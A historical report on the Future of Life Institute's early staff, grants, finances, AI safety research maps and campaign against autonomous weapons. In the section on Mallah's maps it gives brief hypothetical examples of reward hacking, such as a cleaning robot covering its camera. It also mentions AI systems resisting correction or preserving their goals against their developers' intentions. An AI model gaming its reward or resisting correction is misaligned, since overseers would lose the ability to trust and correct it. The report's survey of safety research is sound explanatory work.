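# The Future of Life Institute's early staff and programs, 2015 to 2021

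## How FLI began, who worked there and what it spent, 2014 to 2019

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2014. Volunteers and an unpaid board ran it at first. A small paid staff joined them from about 2016, and by the end of 2017 a core team of six handled its website, podcasts, policy work and research grants. Its first grants, in 2015, funded some of the earliest academic work on AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. FLI stayed small until it received one large donation in 2021. Most of the evidence about the early period comes from FLI's own annual reports, newsletters and podcast transcripts. Its spending figures mostly agree with its tax returns,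 with one large exception in 2015.

### The founding and the Puerto Rico conference

FLI's founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became president; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined the AI company DeepMind; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) describes him as one of FLI's five founding members. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) gives the official launch date as 24 May 2014, when the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel at MIT on the benefits and risks of new technology.

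Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, then seemed at least decades away. Ten years later, Aguirre told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this had made the subject "pleasantly abstract". FLI took in about $200,000 in its first year and spent $22,410.

The group's program came out of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Tallinn alone paid for. Seventy-nine people met for three days of talks on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits the meeting with an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which gathered more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year; a document setting out research priorities; and funding. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, announced that Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for a worldwide research program on keeping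 AI beneficial.

### The 2015 grants

FLI based a grant competition on the priorities document. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting $105 million in total, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced awards to 37 teams. It put the total awarded at $7.1 million, but the awards itemised in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and FLI did not explain the difference. The higher figure is close to the funding available, which was $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

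The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research center on AI strategy and policy. Thirty-two project grants ranged from $20,000 to $342,727. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, received the largest of these for work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and actions match what people value. Other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to spot when a neural network is about to be wrong, and what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. Four smaller grants paid for conferences and teaching.

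According to Open Philanthropy, the terms of Musk's $6 million gift required FLI to pay out $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted level funding for one, two or three years, so every shorter project FLI chose would have left money unspent in the later years. Open Philanthropy's contribution, about a sixth of the total, solved this problem and paid for proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August 2015, after FLI had announced the winners, although Open Philanthropy had told FLI around May that it planned to give at least $1 million.

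Open Philanthropy thought the applicants and the panel's choices were good but criticized the process. FLI had overestimated how many first-round proposals were very strong, the timetable was compressed, and FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets contributed to these withdrawals and to the small number of winning projects on deep learning, the method behind most of the AI progress since. It had not been able to ask the applicants who left.

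By the end of 2016 FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees and 87 workshops they had organized or attended. One of the better-known papers, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, showed how operators could interrupt a learning system without distorting what it learns. These counts measure activity, and some of the work might have happened without the grants. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy tried to judge what difference the grant round had made. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, who had helped FLI administer the competition, picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Six of those had gone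 fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

In the same review, Open Philanthropy said it now thought some academics might relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it, a risk in any new research field with money to spend. It held most of the review's judgments with low confidence because it had not studied the projects in depth. It had also paid for part of the round and sat in on the selection, so it was not a detached judge. The review is still the most probing outside assessment of the 2015 grants.

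### From volunteers to a core team

When the grants went out, FLI had hardly any paid staff. Open Philanthropy called it an "all-volunteer organization" and considered the model inexpensive but somewhat risky, because nobody with a public relations background had worked on the grant program, which drew a good deal of press. In February 2016 Tegmark still described the team as "almost all volunteers working for free".

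FLI began hiring at about that time. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, which explains a grant of March 2016, mentions that FLI had recently hired someone to write and select news for its website, and puts the cost of a two-person communications staff at roughly $150,000 a year. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes "a very small group of full-time employees" and a board that was still unpaid.

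The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* names a core team of six, and the 2018 report names the same people. Their start dates are hard to determine because FLI listed staff and volunteers together in the two earlier reports.

Ariel Conn was on that list for 2015 and became FLI's most regular public voice. She reviewed the institute's year for its newsletter in a piece titled *2015* (Conn, 2015). She later produced the monthly podcast that FLI started in autumn 2016 and spoke for FLI at the United Nations.

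The 2015 report lists Richard Mallah as a volunteer with a full-time job at the software company Cambridge Semantics. A year later he was FLI's director of AI projects. He seems to have had other roles at the time, since the Future of Life Institute's *January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also describes him as senior adviser to several AI companies. He drew FLI's maps of AI safety research.

Lucas Perry, on the list from 2015, introduced himself as a project coordinator in a December 2016 team podcast (Future of Life Institute, 2016). He started a second podcast, on value alignment, in April 2018.

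David Stanley's position is the least clear. In the same podcast, he called himself project coordinator and volunteer coordinator. FLI's annual report, published five months later, described him as a volunteer and a postdoctoral researcher in computational neuroscience at Boston University. The 2017 report and later ones list him as a member of the core team.

Tucker Davey first appears in the report for 2016. He spent much of 2017 interviewing the grant winners and writing about their research. Jessica Cussins, later Cussins Newman, joined during 2017, according to another FLI team podcast, *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017). By November she was writing about FLI's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack.

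Volunteers continued to do work that a larger organization would have paid for, mainly translation. In 2016 Stanley oversaw volunteers who worked more than 300 hours and translated nine of the most popular web pages into eight languages. That is about two months of full-time work for one person, too little to replace the staff. By the end of 2017 FLI had 55 pages in nine languages, and it credited the translations with bringing in over a quarter of a million readers. Eric Gastfriend led a Japanese group that got a translation of the research priorities published in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Jacob Beebe helped recruit Russian translators and ran FLI's Russian social media. Na Li built a team that had contributed more than 30 Chinese translations by the end of 2018.

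### Asilomar, the second grant round and the return to Puerto Rico

The new staff's first large job was the January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, a sequel to the 2015 conference. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) lists Davey, Mallah, Perry and herself among the nine local organizers. The grant winners presented their work at a two-day workshop before the main conference, whose speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. FLI first put attendance at about 160 and later at 146.

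The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles for developing AI. FLI began drafting the list in 2016, gathered comments from the wider field over several rounds, and then gave it to the participants to debate and edit. The principles cover near-term matters such as research culture, privacy and transparency, as well as AI far more capable than people. By the end of 2017, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the list, and California's legislature endorsed it in 2018.

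Tegmark thought the principles had "real teeth" because they named superintelligence and existential risk outright, unlike the vaguer letter of 2015. The signatures show that respectable researchers were now willing to endorse such language. Aguirre, who called the principles FLI's most important work of the year, said in December 2017 that governments and companies were still only formulating policies and that little had yet happened.

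FLI opened its second grant competition the same month, this time for AGI. Tegmark reasoned that near-term safety research had found other funders since 2015, while work on superintelligence had almost none. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report*, 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million, and in July 2018 ten of them shared $2 million that Musk had donated. The itemised awards add up to almost exactly $2 million. About one applicant in eighteen succeeded, compared with about one in eight in 2015.

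The two largest grants were $276,000 each. One went to Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, for a program on AI governance, and the other to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universally capable AI. Other winners studied how to keep rival developers to a safety agreement during a race, and how robots might cooperate with partners they have never met. Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford had also won grants in the first round.

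In January 2019 FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a conference called Beneficial AGI. Preparing for it had been FLI's largest project of 2018. The conference's results are harder to identify than those of the earlier meetings. A month later, Tegmark wrote that it had been a great success and promised that collaborations and initiatives would follow, but he named none and mentioned no joint statement.

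All three meetings were valuable partly because of who attended together. Aguirre told Filan that FLI could once get the heads of several AI laboratories into a room, "smiling and agreeing with each other". By the time of the interview, some of them had become bitter rivals.

### The accounts

The revenue and expenses below are from *Future Of Life Institute*, published by the news organization ProPublica. It uses data from Form 990, the financial return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority each year. The last two columns are from FLI's annual reports.

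| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Spending as FLI reported it | Share FLI put into AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | | |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $2.9 million | 89% |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $2.6 million | 84% |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $2 million | 61% |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $3 million | 75% |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | | |

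These sums look too small for an institute that had received $10 million from one donor and announced $7.1 million in grants within six months, mostly because FLI paid the 2015 winners in instalments that ran into 2018, formally as a series of one-year grants. FLI's own percentages imply that it spent about $8.2 million on AI research from 2015 to 2018, close to the $8.7 million total of the itemised awards in the two rounds.

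The rest of the explanation is that the money for FLI's grants was held in a donor-advised fund, which FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing. In such a fund, a charity holds the money and the donor, or someone the donor appoints, recommends where it should go. FLI headed its list of awards "recommended for funding", which fits this arrangement. Money in the fund would not count as FLI's revenue, and a payment straight from the fund to a university would not count as FLI's expense. This is probably why FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015 while its tax return shows $1.7 million, though FLI never published a reconciliation. The two sets of figures agree closely from 2016 to 2018.

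FLI held no new grant round in 2019, and its return for that year lists the lowest expenses of any year after 2014. It ended 2019 with $2.3 million in hand.

The public record does not show how FLI paid its staff. In every return from 2014 to 2019, FLI reported zero executive pay, which fits an unpaid board. It also reported zero for all other salaries and wages, even in years when it said it had full-time employees. Salaries first appear in the return for 2021. FLI may have hired its staff as contractors, or another organization may have had them on its payroll, and in either case the cost would appear under a different heading. FLI's 2016 outreach budget of about $180,000, or 7% of its spending, would have covered the estimated cost of its two communications staff with a little left over.

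### Open Philanthropy's general support

Open Philanthropy also helped with FLI's operating costs, which grants for research could not cover. It made its first general support grant, of $100,000, in March 2016. Open Philanthropy wrote that the Puerto Rico conference had shown "a combination of network, ability to execute, and values that impressed us", and it expected more good work from FLI's planned AI conferences.

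Open Philanthropy was much less sure about the rest of FLI's plan. It doubted that FLI's published articles would improve press coverage of AI. It also doubted that a campaign to persuade investors to abandon makers of nuclear weapons would change nuclear policy, because it saw only a weak link between divestment and wider attitudes to the weapons. FLI had succeeded by bringing attention and credibility to AI risk, and both doubts reflected a broader concern that other causes might need something else.

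Open Philanthropy still renewed its support. It gave a further $100,000 in May 2017, which it said went mainly towards organizing a new request for research proposals. FLI opened that competition in December. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over two years in June 2018 and added $100,000 in October 2019. It said a $176,000 grant in 2020 was for educational materials about AI risk. Including the 2015 contribution, the six grants come to $1.9 million, of which $726,000 was general support.

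## Richard Mallah's maps of AI safety research, 2015 to 2021

FLI's grants paid for dozens of separate projects, and Richard Mallah tried to show how such work fitted together. His main attempt was a 2017 paper with more than 200 topics and 489 references, based partly on work FLI did in 2015. FLI also published the paper as an interactive diagram.

### The 2015 documents

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the priorities document behind the first grant round, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), with major input from Mallah and János Kramár. The document covers economics and law as well as computer science. Its questions include how to support people who lose jobs to automation, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons.

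The drafters named four technical problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means making sure a system that meets its specification does not still behave badly. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can correct it once it is running.

Verifying an AI system does not guarantee its validity. A proof about the system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ specifies the wrong behavior. The drafters gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could repeatedly dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Further proofs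 would not catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

The drafters then applied the same four problems to AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that a non-negligible chance of such AI justified a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that such AI was likely.

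FLI also published a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly as a source of ideas for grant applicants. It added sections on forecasting and policy, and gave more space to problems such as containing a dangerous system and detecting an intent to deceive. Mallah was one of five people at FLI credited with supplying lists of extra projects. FLI promised to try to update the survey as the field progressed.

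### The 2017 paper

Mallah wrote *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) as material for brainstorming at the Asilomar conference. "Beneficence" was FLI's word for research on making AI do good, beyond avoiding harm. The paper's stated purpose was to provide "a comprehensive map and reference set for the field", but it was still a draft, version 0.41, which Mallah last edited on 2 January 2017.

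Mallah acknowledged borrowing heavily from four research agendas. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for mathematical work on how an ideal AI should reason. One dealt with the theory of rational agents and the other with machine learning. The remaining two agendas were *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and FLI's own 2015 list of priorities. Fifteen people gave feedback, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

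The paper kept the four technical problems of 2015, with validity renamed validation, and added a branch for foundations. It left out the research on economics, law and public policy. One example from each branch gives an idea of the range:

- **Foundations:** Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. A person can know all the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a very large number is prime. Standard probability theory has no place for this kind of doubt.
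- **Verification:** Engineers have mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification. Doing the same for a learning system is harder, because much of its behavior comes from data.
- **Validation:** An impact regularizer penalizes a system for changing its surroundings, so that it does its job with few side effects.
- **Security:** A tripwire is a deliberately planted weakness with an alarm attached. A system that exploits it reveals that it is gaming its reward.
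- **Control:** Scalable oversight is supervision that still works when human feedback is expensive. A system might, for example, receive a reward signal for only a small share of its attempts.

The branches vary widely in size. Validation takes up about 19 of the 35 or so pages, control about five, foundations about four, and verification and security about three each. Mallah put value alignment, reward hacking, common sense and comparisons with human psychology under validation, which also includes four of the five problems in the *Concrete Problems* paper. A branch that holds more than half the field does little to organize it, so the more useful divisions are at lower levels. The hierarchy is up to six levels deep, running from validation through averting instrumental incentives, domesticity, impact measures and impact regularizers to the "defined impact regularizer".

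Some topics did not fit a hierarchy. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work together towards a goal that only the person knows. Mallah described this method in two almost identical entries, one under validation, as a way to teach a system values in advance, and one under control, as a way to supervise a running system.

### The links between topics

Mallah dealt with this problem by linking topics across branches. In the paper, the links are sentences that refer the reader to another section, usually with a reason. In the interactive version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, they are orange lines between points on a diagram. Readers can hover over a topic to see its definition, click on it for a discussion, and hover over a line to see how the two topics are related.

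One chain of links connects three well-known problems:

- **Reward hacking** is when a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A cleaning robot that earns its reward for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera.
- **Goal stability** means that a system keeps its objectives as it learns or modifies itself.
- **Corrigibility** means that a system lets its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down, and does not resist or deceive them.

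According to Mallah, avoiding reward hacking is a "crucial prerequisite" of goal stability, which is itself a prerequisite of corrigibility. He gave little argument for either link, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. Once the robot has found that it can cover its camera, its goal has in effect changed from cleaning to keeping the camera covered. The link to corrigibility is less obvious, because a corrigible system has to let people change its goals. But its willingness to accept those changes has to be stable. A robot whose goals can drift may stop deferring to its operators and treat a technician who comes to uncover the camera as an obstacle.

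The chain crosses three branches, with reward hacking under validation, goal stability under foundations and corrigibility under control. A researcher working on safe shutdown who read only a plain list, or only the chapter on control, would see no reason to read about reward hacking. The links suggest an order of work. They also suggest testing whether a proposed shutdown method still works when the system can influence its own reward.

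"Prerequisite" is too strong a word for some links in the chain. Armstrong and Orseau's work on interrupting a learning system, from the first grant round, made progress without a general solution to reward hacking. The chain also shows corrigibility depending on stable goals but omits that stable goals can make a system harder to correct. Mallah himself noted that an advanced system has an incentive to preserve its preferences even when they conflict with what its developers intended.

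### The value alignment map and who made it

FLI later published a second interactive map, the *Value Alignment Research Landscape*. It added ethics and governance to the technical research, bringing back some of the social questions Mallah had left out in 2017. FLI reasoned that besides building intelligent machines, people also have to decide what the machines are for and create the political conditions and rules that would make a good outcome possible. The map existed by September 2018, when Forbes (2018) quoted its introduction and listed some of its branches.

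FLI did not put an author's name on the map. The most direct evidence of who made it comes from a volunteer who later helped Mallah plan a successor. In an online discussion titled *Updates on FLI's value aligment map*, the volunteer recalled that Mallah had created the map, compiled the references and written most of the text in 2017, but qualified this with "if memory serves right". Another participant said the accompanying document was last edited in January 2017, which matches Mallah's paper. The technical material is therefore almost certainly his.

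The ethics and governance material may have come from someone else, and Lucas Perry is the most likely candidate. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2018 podcast *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry*, Perry divided value alignment into technical, ethical and governance problems, and he wanted people to stop treating it as purely technical. He also spoke of the end towards which intelligence is driven and the "political and social context", and the map's introduction uses very similar language.

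Perry and Chita-Tegmark had helped organize a workshop on the subject in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers there could not agree on even the minimum conditions for deploying AGI safely. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist telling the ethicists, in effect, to just say what to build into the system. The map may have grown out of these discussions. Perry could have written only its introduction, or he and Mallah could have picked up the same phrases from colleagues. The evidence suggests that Mallah was the main author and that Perry probably contributed.

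### The workshops and the consortium

In 2019 Mallah joined an attempt to map AI safety research in a way the whole field would accept. The eight organizers came from five universities, a French government research body, the defense company Lockheed Martin and FLI. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, had won an FLI grant in 2018. In *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that they wanted to agree on terms and include only "generally accepted knowledge", which they might later turn into a formal reference work for engineers. They listed FLI's map as one of three related efforts, along with projects at the University of York and DeepMind.

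The organizers held their first workshop at a large AI conference in 2019 and their second at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, where participants discussed whether the map should cover AGI at all. Many AGI problems, such as value alignment and explaining a system's decisions, have counterparts in existing systems, which was a reason to include it. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would not matter to engineers and regulators for years. Mallah had avoided this choice in his 2017 paper by covering both existing systems and AGI.

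Participants also pointed out that the draft categories lacked policy and governance, and asked whether ethics needed its own category. They were still considering whether to build on an existing taxonomy or start again. They were slow to agree on even the top level, but people from more than a dozen organizations offered to contribute.

This effort became the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an entry in a directory of standards groups, describes the consortium's aim as an interactive, continuously updated knowledge base covering terms, technologies, research gaps, and the people and groups working on each topic. Mallah was the executive director of CLAIS in 2021. His Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Richard Mallah*, attributes the appointment to his mapping work.

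CLAIS never replaced the 2017 map. The volunteer from the online discussion had offered to build its interface in 2020, but overestimated their programming skills and how much they could do during a lockdown. They never published a prototype and stopped work in April 2021. The project wound down for reasons the volunteer called unrelated. The directory still listed CLAIS as active that October, but this is weak evidence that anyone was working on it. Mallah had finished his own map with comments from fifteen people, while the consortium needed agreement, contributors and software before it could publish anything.

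### How well the 2017 map has lasted

Mallah's maps can usefully be compared with the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of AI scientists drew up at a conference in April 2025. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It is not a fully independent test of Mallah's work, because Russell and Tegmark helped lead the project. Mallah also attended the conference, according to SCAI's *Richard MALLAH* (2025), a page on the conference website.

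Many of the 2017 problems remain research topics, including reward hacking, robustness, interpretability, scalable oversight, containment and corrigibility. The Singapore document separates specification and validation from verification, much as FLI did in 2015. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a list from the same year by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, opens with value learning and scalable oversight. Under value learning it still lists inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior. It also lists newer methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

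Foundational topics have lost the most prominence. Logical uncertainty, the ethics of infinite universes and proofs about self-modifying systems have little or no place in the Singapore priorities. Mallah's section on common sense is also dated. He discussed giving a system a core of basic concepts and letting it learn the rest, but language models have since learned much of their common sense from huge amounts of text.

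The paper's largest gap is language models, which have no heading. The omission is understandable because Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, five months after Mallah's last edit. His typical system is an agent that pursues a reward or a formal goal in some environment. He therefore did not cover prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training, or what happens when a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify. However, he described training a system to take actions that a person would rate highly, which is close to how companies later trained their chatbots.

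Two other gaps had less to do with timing. Mallah wrote three sentences on operators misusing their own AI and called technical work on the problem "very underexplored". He also had no branch for measuring how dangerous a particular system is, although he included short entries on software testing and on the theoretical limits of a system's abilities. Risk assessment is one of the three main areas in the Singapore document.

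The evidence that people used the map is scattered. The workshop organizers treated it as a starting point, and a participant in the online discussion found it useful and considered using it as a blueprint for a new directory of the field. In a biography of Mallah, Long Now Boston, which hosts public talks, called the paper a "landmark", but speakers often supply such descriptions themselves. The volunteer knew of no outside review of the map and thought it had been "tucked in a corner of the Internet". Another commenter called it one person's "really good shot" at mapping value alignment.

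The field remained hard to navigate after the map came out. Five years later, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) still described the research landscape as "opaque" and hard for young researchers to enter. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a later attempt, says its writer knew of no single overview of all the work under way. The writer either did not know of FLI's map or considered it too old and too technical to count.

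One author's taxonomy of a young field is bound to become outdated, and Mallah warned that the vast majority of the techniques in the paper were "still in exploratory phases" and that there were probably many topics nobody had thought of yet. His warning is a fair defense against the criticism that he failed to foresee language models, but a weaker defense of a map that stayed online for years without a new version, because newcomers could not tell which parts were out of date. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) handles this better. Its makers published their data and processing code and asked readers to report errors, so that other people can correct or rebuild the review.

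### Mallah's later career

Mallah came to AI safety from industry. He has a computer science degree from Columbia University, and during the financial crisis he ran risk management systems at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. His later biographies give 2014 as the year he joined FLI, which must count his time as a volunteer. From December 2015 he also helped found an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. He co-chaired two recurring workshops on AI safety, SafeAI and AISafety, which hosted the landscape meetings.

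He later founded the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which he still leads, and kept a part-time post at FLI as principal AI safety strategist. He still makes maps, but they now cover risks more than research topics. CARMA's *Our team* lists work on public security, international competition, and the balance between attack and defense. Another CARMA project models how particular AI capabilities could lead to harm on a global scale.

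## Public outreach and policy work, 2015 to 2019

Mallah drew his maps for researchers. Ariel Conn and, from 2017, Jessica Cussins Newman did most of FLI's work for other audiences. Conn explained AI to the public and campaigned against autonomous weapons, while Cussins Newman worked on policy. By FLI's own figures, they reached millions of people, but cases where they changed what a government did are much harder to find.

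### Conn's articles and the website

Conn oversaw FLI's media and outreach from 2015 to 2019, according to her Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Ariel Conn*. She had an English degree and had worked in advertising before she returned to university to study physics and geophysics. Her work at FLI covered AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. In a profile by the institute, also titled *Ariel Conn*, she said it was "impossible to keep up" with so many issues.

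FLI published about a hundred articles on its site in 2017. The most popular, Eric Gastfriend's piece on how many of history's scientists are alive today, had 47,000 readers. Conn's "How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence With Human Values?" came fifth. Its subject is the tenth of the Asilomar AI Principles. That year FLI also began a series that discussed the principles one at a time and asked readers how society could put them into practice.

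The principles needed this kind of discussion because they are brief. The fifth, for example, is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It doesn't specify the standards or what a careful company should do if a rival refuses to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute counted tens of thousands of readers for these discussions, but its report for the year mentions no company or laboratory that changed its practices because of them.

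The volunteers' translations drew about 250,000 people in 2018, roughly as many as in 2017, while the site's total audience grew from nearly a million to well over a million. Chinese had become the fourth most common language among visitors.

FLI also built web pages on biotechnology and on divesting from companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2017 it created the $50,000 Future of Life Award. The first award went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the second to the family of Stanislav Petrov, who disregarded a false missile warning in 1983.

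### The introduction to AI's benefits and risks

Far more people read FLI's general introduction to the subject, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI counted over half a million readers in 2017 and about three quarters of a million in 2018. Its figures sometimes refer to people and sometimes to visits, so the number of separate readers was probably lower. FLI has since added to the page, but the main argument still reflects the institute's early thinking.

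The argument starts from the difference between narrow AI, which does one job such as recognizing faces, and AGI. Designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a system that outdid people at all such work could design a better successor, which could design a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. FLI thought the result might help end war, disease and poverty, but could also be humanity's last great event unless people first learned to align the system's goals with their own.

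According to the page, AI could do great harm in two ways. People could build it for a destructive purpose, as with autonomous weapons, or give it a useful task that it carries out by destructive means. An obedient self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might do exactly that, and its passenger might arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". A far more capable system could do far more damage in the same way without malice, just as engineers who build a dam will flood an anthill though they don't hate ants.

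In most of the rest of the page, FLI rebutted what it regarded as myths. Some were about when human-level AI would arrive, and FLI rejected certainty in either direction. The founders of AI were far too optimistic in thinking that ten people could make a significant advance over the summer of 1956. But the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. FLI had polled AI researchers at its 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and their median guess for human-level AI was 2045, though some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

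FLI also addressed myths about who was worried. In response to the idea that only people ignorant of AI wanted safety research, it cited Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook. It repeated the 2015 priorities document's comparison of safety research to home insurance.

Finally, FLI criticized the newspaper story in which robots become conscious, turn evil and attack. It argued that a driverless car that hits someone does the same harm whether or not it has feelings, and that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that matters for safety, because it steers toward its target. FLI added that a misaligned AI would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could manipulate markets or pay people to act for it.

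These last replies are the most convincing part of the page because they don't depend on any forecast. The page is weaker on how likely the danger is. FLI noted that no law of physics rules out superhuman AI, but this shows only that such AI is possible. Also, researchers who accept an invitation to a conference on AI's future are not a representative sample of their field.

The page also states that the best course is to speed up safety research rather than slow down AI. FLI had abandoned this position by March 2023, when it called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

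### *Slaughterbots*

FLI began its campaign against lethal autonomous weapons in 2015 with an open letter, written with Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. More than 20,000 people signed it. In 2017 Walsh organized another letter with FLI's support, and over 130 leaders of AI companies signed it. FLI and Russell then tried to reach a wider public with a seven-minute film, *Slaughterbots*.

In the film, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find their victims and kill them with a small explosive charge. A company presents the drones as a precise military weapon, but unknown attackers soon use them against politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists in a basic form and that little time is left to act.

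Russell showed the film in November 2017 at a side event of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on these weapons, hosted the event. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons governments consider especially cruel or indiscriminate.

FLI estimated in its report for 2017 that the film had been viewed about 60 million times, and raised the figure to 70 million a year later. It also said it had received more than 60 requests to use the film from news sites, documentary makers, teachers and museums. A companion website had over 200,000 visitors in its first month and a half. The film clearly spread widely, but the view counts are FLI's estimates across several platforms, and they do not measure how many people watched to the end or came to support a ban.

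### The dispute with Paul Scharre

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticized the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that small armed drones were feasible and that terrorists already used crude ones. His objection was to the scenario, which he thought required four doubtful assumptions:

- Governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
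- Nobody would have an effective defense against them.
- Governments would be unable to keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists would be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought defenders had many options, from jamming to simple physical barriers. He also doubted that a treaty would help much against terrorists, who could build crude drones from commercial parts no matter what treaties governments signed.

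Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that the drones could become a weapon of mass destruction even if no government set out to build one. An army might buy them as ordinary weapons, but because each drone needs no operator, a small group that obtained a large number could release them all at once. They thought Scharre was too confident about defenses, citing the worldwide trade in assault rifles as evidence that mass-produced weapons do not stay with the armies that order them. They argued that a treaty could keep arms companies from producing the drones in bulk even if it could not stop every homemade device.

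The reply answers Scharre's first and third assumptions well, but it is weaker on the second because neither side could know how well defenses would keep up with weapons that did not yet exist in large numbers. On the treaty, the two sides were partly discussing different dangers. Scharre was right that a ban would not stop a terrorist with a few modified drones. But the attacks in the film require thousands of drones, and a ban on production could make those harder to get if the countries with the largest arms industries joined it.

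### The pledge and the United Nations

Tegmark announced FLI's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at a large AI conference in July 2018. The companies and researchers who signed it promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. The *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported more than 220 organizations and 2,800 individuals as signatories. By February 2019, 244 organizations and 3,187 people from 90 countries had signed, including Google DeepMind, University College London, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

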